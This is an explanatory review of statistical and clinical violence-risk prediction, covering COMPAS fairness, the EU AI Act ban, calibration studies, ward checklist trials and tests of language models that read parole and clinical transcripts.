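Eric Loomis raised both the statistical and the moral objection in *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he had a right to an individualized sentence, that the scores described groups,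 and that he couldn't check the formula because its developer kept it secret.

The court upheld his sentence because the judge had given other reasons for it. It ruled that Wisconsin judges may consider the scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Reports containing the scores must also warn judges that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.

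That warning would apply equally to a psychiatrist's prediction. The limit on how judges use the scores makes more sense, because it concerns what someone's punishment should depend on, but it is hard to follow. A judge has no reason to read a score unless it might change the sentence, and if it does, the score has helped determine how long someone spends in prison.

### The European ban

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act goes further than the Wisconsin court did. It prohibits AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely by profiling them or by assessing their personality traits and characteristics. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, this is because the law should judge people on their actual behavior, not their predicted behavior. The article makes no exception for accurate systems, even perfectly calibrated ones.

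The Forum also describes a Dutch case that was mainly about accuracy. The justice ministry told the probation service to fix or stop using OxRec, an algorithm it had been running about 44,000 times a year, after an investigation found that it misjudged the risk of reoffending in a quarter of cases. One problem was outdated data, which the service could replace, but that would not address the objection to judging people by a profile at all.

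The ban took effect on February 2, 2025, and authorities could enforce it from that August. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that nobody had announced any enforcement. In July 2026 the European Union amended Article 5 to also ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual sexual images of people, but left point (d) unchanged. Crime-prediction systems that the ban doesn't cover still count as high-risk, and the same amendment postponed the main requirements for them to December 2, 2027.

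The European Commission has published guidelines on how to interpret the ban, though they are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. In one example from the guidelines, reported by the law firm Wiggin, police predict criminal behavior using only people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status, which would presumably break the law.

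The ban mainly covers police and those acting for them, which can include a private company if the law gives it public powers or the police ask it to make predictions. It does not cover predictions about places, or systems used only for national security. Because of the word "solely", systems that also use other information can fall outside the ban, although the guidelines require that information to be real, substantial and meaningful.

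Police may also use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. If a witness had seen Mark swing the bottle, officers could use AI to help assess his part in the attack. They could not legally use AI to pick him out as a future attacker from his age and address alone, even if an officer approved the result as a formality.

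## New settings, causes and prevention

Where the law lets a hospital or court use a risk score, the score usually comes from studies done some years earlier on different people in a different place. When researchers tried the VRAG in Zurich, the percentages from Ontario predicted that about twice as many men would be violent as actually were.

*Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviews 50 studies that tested 36 risk instruments on a total of 10,460 patients discharged from secure psychiatric hospitals in 12 countries. In the larger independent tests, the average AUC for violent reoffending was 0.69 for both the VRAG and an older version of the HCR-20, and 0.64 for the Static-99, which was designed to predict sexual offending. Across all the studies of violent reoffending, AUCs ranged from 0.39, worse than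 guessing, to 0.86. Small samples probably explain some of that spread, since 19 of the 50 studies had fewer than 100 patients.

Only one of the 50 studies reported calibration. It tested FoVOx, a Swedish tool that Seena Fazel, a co-author of the review, had helped develop. For nearly all of these instruments, a hospital cannot tell from this research whether 30 of every 100 patients given a 30% risk become violent.

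Fazel also worked on OxRec, the algorithm that the Dutch justice ministry told its probation service to fix or stop using. Its developers built it with data on Swedish prisoners. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues tested it on 1,770 people in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (2023). It ranked them fairly well, with an AUC of 0.71, but their actual risk was two to three times what it predicted. Within two years 43% had reoffended violently, compared with 21% in the Swedish data.

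Beaudry and colleagues fixed this by recalibrating the tool, which means keeping its weights but adjusting the probabilities to fit local results. The simplest recalibration multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. Moving a typical risk from 21% to 43% requires multiplying the odds by about 2.8, which would raise a 10% risk to 24% and a 40% risk to 65%. Nobody changes places in the ranking, so the AUC stays the same. The new percentages fitted well, though the researchers checked them on the same 1,770 people they had used to make the adjustment.

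The English prisoners may not have been much more violent than the Swedish ones. Beaudry and colleagues counted anyone the police suspected of a violent offense, while the Swedish researchers counted only convictions. Official reoffending rates in the two countries are similar.

### Scores that go out of date

A formula can also become less accurate over time in the city where researchers built it. In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) followed 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. They trained models on people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict who would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s. A model with six standard risk factors, such as family poverty and poor self-control, overestimated the younger group's risk by about 89%, and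 a model with 35 factors overestimated it by 56%. Both models overestimated risk for the Black, Latino and white members of that group.

Recalibration would not fully solve this problem, because the ranking changed too. Montana and colleagues compared the old models with new ones trained on the younger group. On average, only 53% of the people an old model put in the riskiest quarter were also in the new model's riskiest quarter. Some of this difference may be noise, as the study was fairly small. But the overlap between different kinds of model trained on the older group was much higher, at 65% to 98%.

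FoVOx has done better on new patients. In *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* (2026), Sivak, Forsman and colleagues tested it on 767 Swedish patients discharged between 2014 and 2023. Its AUC fell from 0.77 in the original data to about 0.70, but its risk percentages were still mostly accurate.

A person's score can also become outdated. A man who has spent three years in the community without an offense is probably less dangerous than he seemed at release, but a score based only on his record then will not reflect this. *Dynamic Prediction of Reoffending in Individuals Given Community Sentences* (2025) reports that models which ignore offense-free time become significantly inaccurate as that time passes.

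### What police records leave out

Of the 50 studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed, 47 measured violence or crime by new offenses, usually from police or court records. As the emergency-room study by Lidz and colleagues suggested, such records miss a good deal of violence.

In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues examined how often police make an arrest when they know about a crime. They used records of almost 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 American states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one offender and one victim, both recorded as either Black or white.

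| Offense | Arrests, white offenders | Arrests, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Black offenders had lower arrest rates than white offenders, the opposite of what many people would expect, and much of the difference comes from where the offenders live. Police in Memphis made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, compared with 54% in Nashville. Within each city, the rates for Black and white offenders were similar. But Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. They could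 not tell from their data which explanation was right. Some police agencies may also have failed to report incidents that led to no arrest, which would make their arrest rates look too high.

Suppose two men, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, each have a 40% chance of committing one simple assault that the police learn about. At those arrest rates, the man in Memphis has about a 10% chance of arrest and the man in Nashville about 22%. A formula trained on arrests would rate the man in Nashville about twice as dangerous if it included city as an input. If it didn't, it would give both men the same figure, which would be wrong for each of them even as a prediction of arrest.

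The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Fogliato and colleagues note ample evidence that racial minorities are more likely to be arrested for drug and traffic offenses, which police actively look for. A tool that predicts any arrest may therefore overstate Black defendants' risk of offending, although one that predicts arrest for assault may understate it.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, the commercial tool that Dressel and Farid's online volunteers matched, predicts new offenses of any kind. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years, counting a medium or high score as a flag.

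| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Share of flagged people who were arrested again | 63% | 59% |
| Share of people not arrested again who had been flagged | 45% | 23% |
| Share of people arrested again who had not been flagged | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica stressed the last two rows. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, stressed the second row, where flagged defendants in both groups had roughly the same probability of arrest. It also said ProPublica had inflated the false alarms by counting medium scores as flags. But when ProPublica counted only high scores, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged.

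*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) describes an error in how ProPublica assembled its COMPAS data, which raised the overall rate of new arrests from about 36% to 45%. Correcting the error also changes the predictive values, but it hardly affects the rates of false alarms and misses that ProPublica criticized.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' demands generally cannot both be met. Two invented groups of 100 people illustrate the conflict. In group A, 50 people will reoffend, and in group B, 20 will. A tool correctly flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group. The table shows two ways it could treat group B.

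| | Group A | Group B, same predictive value as A | Group B, same error rates as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Harmless people flagged | 20 | 8 | 32 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% | 27% |
| Share of harmless people flagged | 40% | 10% | 40% |

If flags are correct 60% of the time in both groups, a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. To give harmless people in both groups the same chance of being flagged, the tool would have to flag 24 more harmless people in group B, which would make most flags in that group wrong.

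The general rule follows from counting. Let b be the base rate, S the sensitivity and V the positive predictive value. The flagged reoffenders make up S × b of the group. For each of them there are (1 − V) ÷ V flagged people who are harmless. Dividing those by the harmless share of the group, 1 − b, gives:

share of harmless people flagged = S × [(1 − V) ÷ V] × [b ÷ (1 − b)]

Suppose a method has the same sensitivity (the share of violent people it flags) and the same positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who turn out to be violent) in two groups. If the groups have different base rates of violence, the method's false positive rates must also differ. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes the exception of a method that never flags a harmless person, but no instrument for predicting violence comes close to that.

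ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* also pointed out that the likelihood ratio of a higher score was greater for white defendants (2.23) than for Black defendants (1.61), and concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. ProPublica's own table shows the reverse, with reoffending rates of 59% for white defendants with higher scores and 63% for Black defendants with higher scores. A higher score was stronger evidence of reoffending for white defendants, but their base rate was lower.

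The formula also applies to a judge who decides whom to detain without a tool, so abandoning COMPAS would not remove the conflict. Which inequality matters more depends partly on what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova mentions agencies that use scores to decide who gets extra help. Harmless people lose little by being flagged for help, so equal predictive values seem the more sensible aim there. When flagged people are jailed, the harmless people in group A have a serious complaint, even though the tool is equally reliable for both groups.

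Both sides also took the arrest figures as their standard, though part of the gap between 51% and 39% may reflect policing.

### When a prediction changes what happens

Staff usually act on predictions they believe. Suppose a hospital flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would assault someone if nobody intervened, and sends a nurse to visit all of them every week. The visits prevent half the assaults. A researcher who follows these patients will find 20 assaults and report that the flag was right only 20% of the time, although the hospital had correctly identified a group with a 40% risk without the visits.

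Ogonah and colleagues point out that when staff use an instrument to manage patients, researchers cannot easily tell a false alarm from harm that staff prevented. Most of the studies they reviewed did not consistently record supervision or readmission to hospital, so nobody can correct the results for the effects of either.

Retraining the formula on the new data could make matters worse. The formula would then put the risk for patients of this kind at 20%. If the hospital stopped the visits because 20% seemed low enough, the risk would go back up to 40%. To avoid this, the hospital has to record who got visits and estimate what would have happened without the visits.

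A prediction might also help cause the outcome it predicts, for instance if a man loses his hostel place because of a high score and starts drinking again. Crocker and Leclair (2025), in *From risky individuals to risky systems*, argue that forensic research has concentrated on dangerous individuals and neglected how institutions and policies create risk. They propose a framework for studying this but offer no new evidence on how often it happens.

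### Predictors and levers

To prevent violence, a hospital needs to know what effect its actions would have, and the best predictors of violence may not help with that. In a hypothetical example, 100 patients leave a hospital and 25 of them assault someone within a year.

| Fact about the patient | Violent, among 50 with it | Violent, among 50 without it |
|---|---|---|
| First offense before age 15 | 20 (40%) | 5 (10%) |
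| Untreated delusions | 15 (30%) | 10 (20%) |

Age at first offense predicts assault much better than delusions do, with an AUC of 0.70 against 0.57, but doctors can treat only the delusions. If delusions cause the whole difference between the 30% and 20% assault rates, treatment that eliminates the delusions will prevent five of the 25 assaults.

The table doesn't show whether delusions cause violence. Perhaps many of the deluded patients take amphetamines, which cause delusions and also make people violent in other ways. Medication might then clear up the delusions without preventing any assaults. A formula used only for prediction works equally well either way, but a doctor choosing a treatment has to know whether the delusions cause the violence.

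The case for understanding a person is strongest when the aim is prevention. Allport wanted to know the causes of John Brown's conduct, and someone who knew them could say what would change it. Facts about a person that cannot be changed still have some use in prevention, because they can help a hospital decide whom to treat first.

The same difficulty arises with real data. When Sivak and colleagues updated FoVOx, they found that patients with a history of violent crime reoffended violently at 3.9 times the rate of other patients. Patients who left hospital on clozapine, an antipsychotic, reoffended at 0.3 times the rate of patients who did not. A doctor can prescribe clozapine but can't change a patient's history. If the drug caused the whole difference, prescribing it would cut the rate of reoffending by about 70%.

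But doctors chose which patients got clozapine. The drug requires regular blood tests, so doctors may have preferred patients who were likely to cooperate, and those patients may have been less dangerous even without it. Sivak and colleagues adjusted for diagnosis, age and several other factors, but not for everything a doctor notices. Only a trial that assigned the drug at random would rule this explanation out.

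Plausible ways to prevent violence can fail in randomized trials. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned 708 patients with psychosis to ordinary case managers, who looked after 30 to 35 patients each, or to case managers with only 10 to 15, who could give each patient more attention. Over two years, the researchers found no significant reduction in violence with the smaller caseloads.

### Case formulation

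Clinicians record their ideas about what makes a patient violent in a case formulation, like the one the current HCR-20 asks for. For Mark, the man with the bottle, it might read roughly as follows:

> Mark gets into fights when he is drunk and thinks someone is making fun of him. He drinks most when he is out of work. He has not been violent when sober. If he loses his job and goes back to his old bar, he is likely to hit someone. He should have treatment for his drinking, and his probation officer should see him within a week if he is laid off.

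A score of +7 contains none of this. The formulation also makes claims that someone could check, and it would be wrong if Mark turned out to have had three fights while sober.

There is little direct evidence on whether formulations are reliable or useful. Ogonah and colleagues say only that instruments which include one "might aid clinicians" in planning. The indirect evidence is discouraging, because the two raters in the HCR-20 study of 50 patients agreed poorly about future circumstances, which a formulation depends on. If raters cannot agree on whether a patient will face stress after discharge, they are unlikely to agree on how he will respond to it.

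Ogonah and colleagues also found that the ten historical items of the HCR-20 predicted violence about as well as all 20, with an average AUC of 0.72 for the historical items and 0.69 for the full set. The other ten items cover the patient's present state and future, which are much of what an interview is meant to assess, but they made no measurable difference to the ranking. They might still be worth including if they lead to better treatment, but that needs to be shown.

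### Does assessment prevent violence?

In 2018, Jodi Viljoen and two colleagues reviewed 73 studies of what happens after professionals start using risk tools. Palo Alto University's *The link between risk assessment and management* summarizes their review. Two randomized trials of a short checklist on psychiatric wards found less violence. A randomized trial of the START, a longer structured assessment, found no significant change. Nine studies compared violence or offending before and after an agency adopted a tool, and two of the nine found a fall. Viljoen and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that tools reduce violence.

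They also found a likely reason. Some professionals filled in the forms and then ignored the results, even when their employers required them to use them. High-risk people often got more services, but many of the problems the tools identified went untreated. For example, an assessor may correctly identify a man's drinking as the main danger, but the man may still wait six months for treatment.

The checklist in the successful trials was the Brøset Violence Checklist, which predicts violence over the next day or less. A nurse marks whether a patient is confused, irritable or boisterous, has made verbal or physical threats, or has attacked objects. A Swiss version adds the nurse's overall impression of the risk, marked on a sliding scale, so a hunch becomes one more item in the formula, as Laune's prison hunches could have been. *Predicting inpatient violence using an extended version of the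 Brøset-Violence-Checklist* reports an AUC of 0.89 on new patients. That is far better than the long-range instruments, probably because a patient who is shouting threats is already showing what he may do in the next few hours.

In the Swiss trial, researchers randomly assigned four wards to use this version and five to wait. Nurses rated each new patient twice a day for three days. For a high score, the form suggested that staff discuss preventive measures from a list, and for a very high one it recommended a team meeting. The table gives the number of events per 100 patient-days in the three months before the trial and the three months during it.

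| | Checklist wards, before | Checklist wards, during | Waiting wards, before | Waiting wards, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe aggression | 1.33 | 0.78 | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| Physical attacks | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Coercion, such as seclusion or forced medication | 2.40 | 1.75 | 1.09 | 1.20 |

Severe aggression fell by 41% on the checklist wards and by 15% on the others. But the checklist wards started with more violence, and wards having an unusually bad few months tend to improve anyway. By the end, the two groups had almost the same rate of attacks. With only nine wards, one new manager or very violent patient could also noticeably change the results.

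The second trial included 597 patients on four wards in Rotterdam. Nurses on two of the wards used the checklist every day of a patient's stay, along with several other scales, and discussed the results with the team. Aggressive incidents there fell from 4.9 a week to 1.7, while on the other two wards they rose from 3.5 to 3.9. Compared with the other wards, time in seclusion fell by 45%, though staff did not seclude patients significantly less often. Staff may have noticed sooner when it was safe to let someone out.

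In both trials, the staff who recorded the violence knew whether their ward was using the checklist. The Swiss researchers checked whether this had affected reporting by searching patient files covering 460 days of treatment. They found only five unreported incidents, all minor.

*Validation of a violence risk screening for youth in psychiatric inpatient care* counts a Danish study as a third randomized trial and says the three trials cut violence and coercion by 30–70%. But Hvidhjelm, Sestoft and colleagues (2016), in *Aggression in Psychiatric Wards*, call the Danish design only "semi-random".

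Other wards have had less success. Florisse and Delespaul (2020), in *Monitoring risk assessment on an acute psychiatric ward*, compared 26 weeks before a Dutch ward adopted risk assessment with 26 weeks afterward. Aggression did not fall, time in seclusion rose by more than ten hours on average, and nurses felt more stressed and spent more time on paperwork. The study had no comparison ward, so something else may have caused these changes. *Aligning Assessment With Intervention* (2026) describes a site that recorded 107 injuries in a year, 40 of them in cases where the patient's checklist score was zero. Either the nurses had scored carelessly or many patients showed none of the warning signs on the checklist.

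Short checklists probably reduce violence on wards where staff act on the results. The trials tested the checklists together with staff discussions, so they can't show how much the prediction contributed. They also provide little evidence about parole or discharge, where any violence may be a year away and no team meets every morning to discuss the risk.

### General knowledge and one clinician's insight

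The ward trials are evidence that violence tends to fall when nurses look for certain signs and plan a response. A nurse can use this general causal knowledge without knowing why a particular patient is shouting. Similarly, if a good trial showed that clozapine prevents assaults by patients with schizophrenia, any doctor could prescribe it for that purpose.

In Mark's formulation, his psychiatrist makes the more specific claim that drinking, rather than the company he keeps in bars, explains his fights. Trials might show that treatment for drinking reduces violence among men who drink, but she could still be wrong about Mark even if the treatment works for most men.

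She will not learn much from Mark's later conduct. More than half of the Ontario men with scores like his had no recorded violence in seven years. If he has a peaceful year after treatment, she may feel that she understood him, but he might well have stayed out of trouble without her.

Researchers could test her insight, and that of clinicians like her, with a different kind of trial. Clinicians would write a formulation for every patient and recommend a treatment based on it. Half the patients, chosen at random, would get that treatment. The other half would be treated according to a simple rule, such as alcohol treatment for everyone who drinks heavily. If the first half committed fewer assaults, this would show that the clinicians knew something about their patients that the rule left out.

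## Language models that read case files

Mark's formulation is a paragraph of prose, and until recently only a person could turn such a paragraph into a prediction. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do this too. Companies train them on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, then train them further to follow instructions. A parole board could paste in a hearing transcript, ask how likely the prisoner is to be arrested again, and get a percentage with a paragraph of reasons.

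Language models don't fit neatly into Meehl's division between clinical and statistical prediction. Like the VRAG, they combine information by computation. But like a clinician, they can use anything in the file, not just facts chosen in advance. If Mark's file mentioned that a car crash had paralyzed him, a good model would probably estimate a much lower risk, even if its designers hadn't thought of paralysis.

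| | Clinician | Formula such as the VRAG | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable information | Anything in the file or interview | Listed facts that someone has coded | Anything in the text supplied |
| Source of the weights | Training and experience | Outcomes of earlier people | Mostly general text |
| Same case judged twice | Answer may differ | Same answer | Answer may differ |
| Reasons for one case | A stated account | The points themselves | A stated account |

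A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so two runs on the same file can give different percentages. Users can often turn off most of this randomness, but rewording the question or updating the model may still change the answer. The model together with its instructions and settings is therefore the closest equivalent to Meehl's fixed rule, and a hospital that changes any of these is in effect using a new instrument.

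### GPT-5 and 113 parole hearings

Laqueur and Copus (2026), in *Computational Clinical Judgment*, gave seven language models the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asked for each person's risk of being arrested again. They compared the answers with those of a machine learning model trained on 4,000 cases and 91 administrative variables, apparently the one from their earlier study of New York's parole board. OpenAI's GPT-5, which nobody had trained on arrest outcomes for this task, predicted better than that model.

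In most of the 136 studies that Grove and colleagues reviewed, clinicians also had more information than the formula, and they rarely did better. GPT-5 seems to have made good use of the extra information, but the comparison can't show whether GPT-5 weighed the facts better than the formula or had better facts. A transcript records how a man talks about his crime and what he plans to do after release, which the formula's administrative data leave out.

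Language models have done less well when given only the kind of data that formulas use. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports a case study of sentenced defendants in which a language model's predictions of reoffending explained nothing beyond what the recorded facts did. This was a weak test, because the recorded facts hardly predicted reoffending either. Brown, Yan and colleagues found in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* that language models predicted medical outcomes from health records less well than models trained on local patients. GPT-5's advantage may therefore come mostly from the transcripts. Researchers could check this by giving GPT-5 only the 91 variables, or by adding its prediction to the formula as a ninety-second variable, which is how Laune's prison hunches should have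 been tested.

The transcripts may also have included risk scores from COMPAS. The Vera Institute read the hearing transcripts of men refused parole in New York and reported their COMPAS scores, so board members apparently mention the scores at hearings. If they did so in these 113 hearings, GPT-5 could have gained accuracy by repeating a score that may not have been an input to the formula.

With only 113 people, luck could also explain a fairly large difference. If a third of them were arrested again, roughly the rate among men the New York board released in 2015, an AUC of 0.79 measured on this group would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.69 to 0.89. GPT-5 would then need to beat the formula by about 0.1 to rule out luck, or by somewhat less if the two tended to misjudge the same people.

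Testing seven models makes it more likely that at least one will beat the formula by chance. If all seven were only as accurate as the formula, at least one would still score higher than it more than half the time, and up to seven times in eight if their errors were unrelated. This matters less if the researchers expected GPT-5 to do best before they ran the test.

The selective labels problem applies here too. A man who told the board he wanted revenge would probably still be in prison, so the test can't show whether GPT-5 would identify people a board refuses for good reason. In their earlier study, Laqueur and Copus note that New York's board released 44% of applicants in 2018, up from about 20% a few years before. Transcripts from 2018 would therefore include many men the earlier board would have kept in prison.

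GPT-5's training text might also have included some of the outcomes. If it contained a newspaper report that a parolee had committed another crime, the model could have connected his name with the outcome. Most arrests never make the news, so this probably affects few cases. Removing names would help, though the details of a notorious crime can identify a man without his name. The safest test would be to have the model make predictions from hearings held after its training ended, then wait for the outcomes.

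The study also covers arrests in general rather than violence specifically. In New York in 2015, 6% of released men were arrested for a violent felony within three years. At that rate, a group of 113 would include about seven such people, far too few to compare methods. GPT-5's successors may do better on the same transcripts, but there seems to be no published test of them yet.

### Agreement with experts

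Most other studies of language models in this field measure how closely the models agree with people, which is easier than measuring accuracy because researchers don't have to wait for an outcome. In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) tested three language models on predicting reoffending, and measured their accuracy separately from their agreement with human predictions and existing formulas.

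*Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026) compares recommendations from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 cases. But a model that perfectly matched New York's parole board would refuse parole to many low-risk men, as the board does, and a model that agreed perfectly with the emergency-room clinicians studied by Lidz and colleagues would have an AUC of only about 0.59.

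Farber (2025), in *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, had human experts and language models rate the same invented cases with the HCR-20. The models rated risk higher than the experts did and agreed with each other more. They put more weight on a person's history and often recommended more intensive management, while the experts put more weight on recent improvement and the prospects for rehabilitation.

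The people in Farber's cases were fictional, so nobody can say whose ratings were too high or too low. The models' emphasis on history may be sensible, because Ogonah and colleagues found that the ten historical items of the HCR-20 predicted violence about as well as all 20. Consistency is useful, as Goldberg's formulas showed, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

The prototype in *AI-Enabled Forensic Risk Assessment* carries out a whole TRAP-18 assessment of a possible terrorist. It codes the checklist's items, writes a justification, estimates a probability using Bayes' rule and produces a narrative. Its codings of the warning behaviors were highly consistent with those of human raters. The probability is harder to trust because it still depends on a guess about how often harmless people show the same behaviors.

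In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 180 people about a past period of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, violence from a partner, or substance misuse, and wrote a short case description from each person's answers. Two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, then rated how serious the risk was. The table shows how often the models' ratings matched the person's own.

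| Kind of risk | People | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide or self-harm | 52 | 80% | 78% |
| Violence from a partner | 50 | 88% | 86% |
| Substance misuse | 78 | 83% | 79% |

The high agreement on partner violence is weak evidence that a model can predict who will be violent, because these people were describing what partners had already done to them. The standard was their own opinion of how much danger they had been in. The researchers had also used GPT-4 to help polish the case descriptions, which may have made them easier for GPT-4 to classify. Vowels and colleagues say they were not trying to predict future outcomes.

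When 111 of the participants later saw a model's response to their own case, about 70% felt understood by it. Feeling understood could matter a great deal to someone seeking help, but a patient may also feel understood by a psychiatrist who wrongly predicts what the patient will do.

### Reading symptoms from interviews

Language models may be more useful for collecting information than for making the final prediction. Dawes thought people were good at recognizing and coding relevant facts but poor at combining them. If a model could code those facts from a transcript, a tested formula could combine them, and an assessor wouldn't have to spend hours on each form.

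*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) tested the first half of this idea. An actor played patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia in three interviews. Ten models read the transcripts and rated 100 symptoms as present, absent or impossible to assess. After watching one or more of the interviews on video, 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers, did the same. The standard was the consensus of three experts.

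The two best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, each matched the experts on 72% of items, compared with an average of 68% for the clinicians, even though the models could not see the patient's face or movements. The clinicians tended to give a definite answer where the experts thought none was possible, while GPT-5.1 tended to call a symptom impossible to assess when the experts had marked it absent. When two clinicians disagreed, letting GPT-5.1 decide gave more accurate ratings than picking one of the two at random. There were only three interviews, all acted, so the exact ranking is not reliable.

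*Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that anyone can download on 678 partial transcripts of real interviews with 373 people. It compared the models' assessments with researchers' ratings of whether each person met the criteria for a high risk of psychosis. The best model had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 58%. It often exaggerated mild symptoms. In eight of the 15 cases where its scores were furthest from the researchers', it had treated unusual but normal experiences, such as mistrust after being badly treated, as signs of illness.

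About 79% of this model's flags were correct, because most people in the study met the criteria. In a clinic where 5% of people met them, Bayes' rule implies that only about 10% of its flags would be correct. A similar model that read interviews for signs of violence would have the same problem, and serious violence is usually rarer than 5%.

### What a model's percentage means

A language model can produce a risk figure in at least three ways, and none of them guarantees good calibration.

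- **Asking for a number.** The user asks for a percentage and the model writes one, as it would write any other text.
- **Comparing two answers.** The user asks a yes-or-no question and measures how probable the model makes each answer as the next word. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes an early test of this kind on the Florida defendants from ProPublica's COMPAS investigation. If "yes" has a probability of 30% and "no" 20%, scaling them to add up to 100% gives a risk of 60%.
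- **Counting imagined futures.** A model trained on medical records can generate 100 possible futures for one patient. If 60 of them include a return to hospital, it reports a 60% risk. Stanford HAI's *Why Zero-Shot Clinical Predictions Are Risky* warns that such frequencies come from simulated patterns and need not match what happens to real patients.

Good results on general tests don't show that a language model can judge dangerousness. *Evaluating LLMs as risk scores*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that standard benchmarks mostly measure accuracy on questions whose answers can be worked out. No one can work out whether a particular person will hit someone next year, so a court needs the model to give a probability that accurately reflects that uncertainty.

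A hospital could recalibrate a language model's figures against local outcomes, as Beaudry and colleagues did with OxRec, but this takes many cases. If a model estimated a 40% risk for each of 30 people and 12 of them were arrested, the observed rate would match the estimate exactly, but the true rate for such people could plausibly be from 25% to 58%. The hospital would also have to recheck the calibration whenever the company updated the model.

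Another difficulty is that a model's performance can depend on how its instructions are worded. Lenz and colleagues ran each model twice on the same interviews, once with only the basic instructions and once with the official symptom definitions added. The definitions slightly improved the two best models but made several others worse.

| Model | Agreement with experts, no definitions | With definitions |
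|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 70% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 70% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67% | 62% |
| Qwen3-Next | 66% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 40% | 54% |

Better instructions can also make a serious error much less common. *New model, old risks* reports that when researchers added one false medical detail to otherwise ordinary cases, GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on it in 65% of runs. An extra instruction cut this to about 8%. An agency therefore has to test the exact instructions it will use, because results from another set may not carry over.

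*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports that models do not reliably revise their judgments as the facts about a patient change. A parole board would need to test whether a model has this problem, since a prisoner often returns for a second hearing two years later with a new record.

### Stated reasons and accountable opinions

Laqueur and Copus found that GPT-5's stated justifications did not reliably explain its predictions. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names what produced the answer, and they can test this by changing the file. Suppose a model puts Mark's risk of arrest at 40% and gives his drinking as the main reason. A researcher then deletes every mention of drinking and runs the model again. Drinking mattered if the figure falls to 25%, but if it stays at 40%, the stated reason was not the real one.

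Researchers can also keep the important facts of a case the same and change a detail that should not matter. *New model, old risks* describes medical tests in which the cases differed only in a label for the patient's social group. With several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended a mental-health assessment every time. The symptoms were the same under every label, so any justification that mentioned only symptoms would have been incomplete.

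The evidence a model gives for its score is sometimes false. Zhu and colleagues had experts check a sample of the summaries that their best model wrote to justify its scores. Most were accurate, but 2.7% contained an invented detail that affected the score. Typically, the model wrote that a symptom was distressing or disrupted the person's life, though the person had never said so. The wording came from the scoring instructions.

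In *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* (2026), the psychiatrist Alexandre Hudon treats such failures as a reason to keep language models away from expert opinions. He argues that a court report must show how the expert got from the facts to the conclusion, and that the expert must answer for it personally. A psychiatrist can explain under cross-examination why she gave one witness's account more weight than another's, and can change her mind when a lawyer shows her something new. Hudon would let AI transcribe interviews, index documents and build chronologies, because someone can check the results against the originals, but he would not let it shape conclusions about risk.

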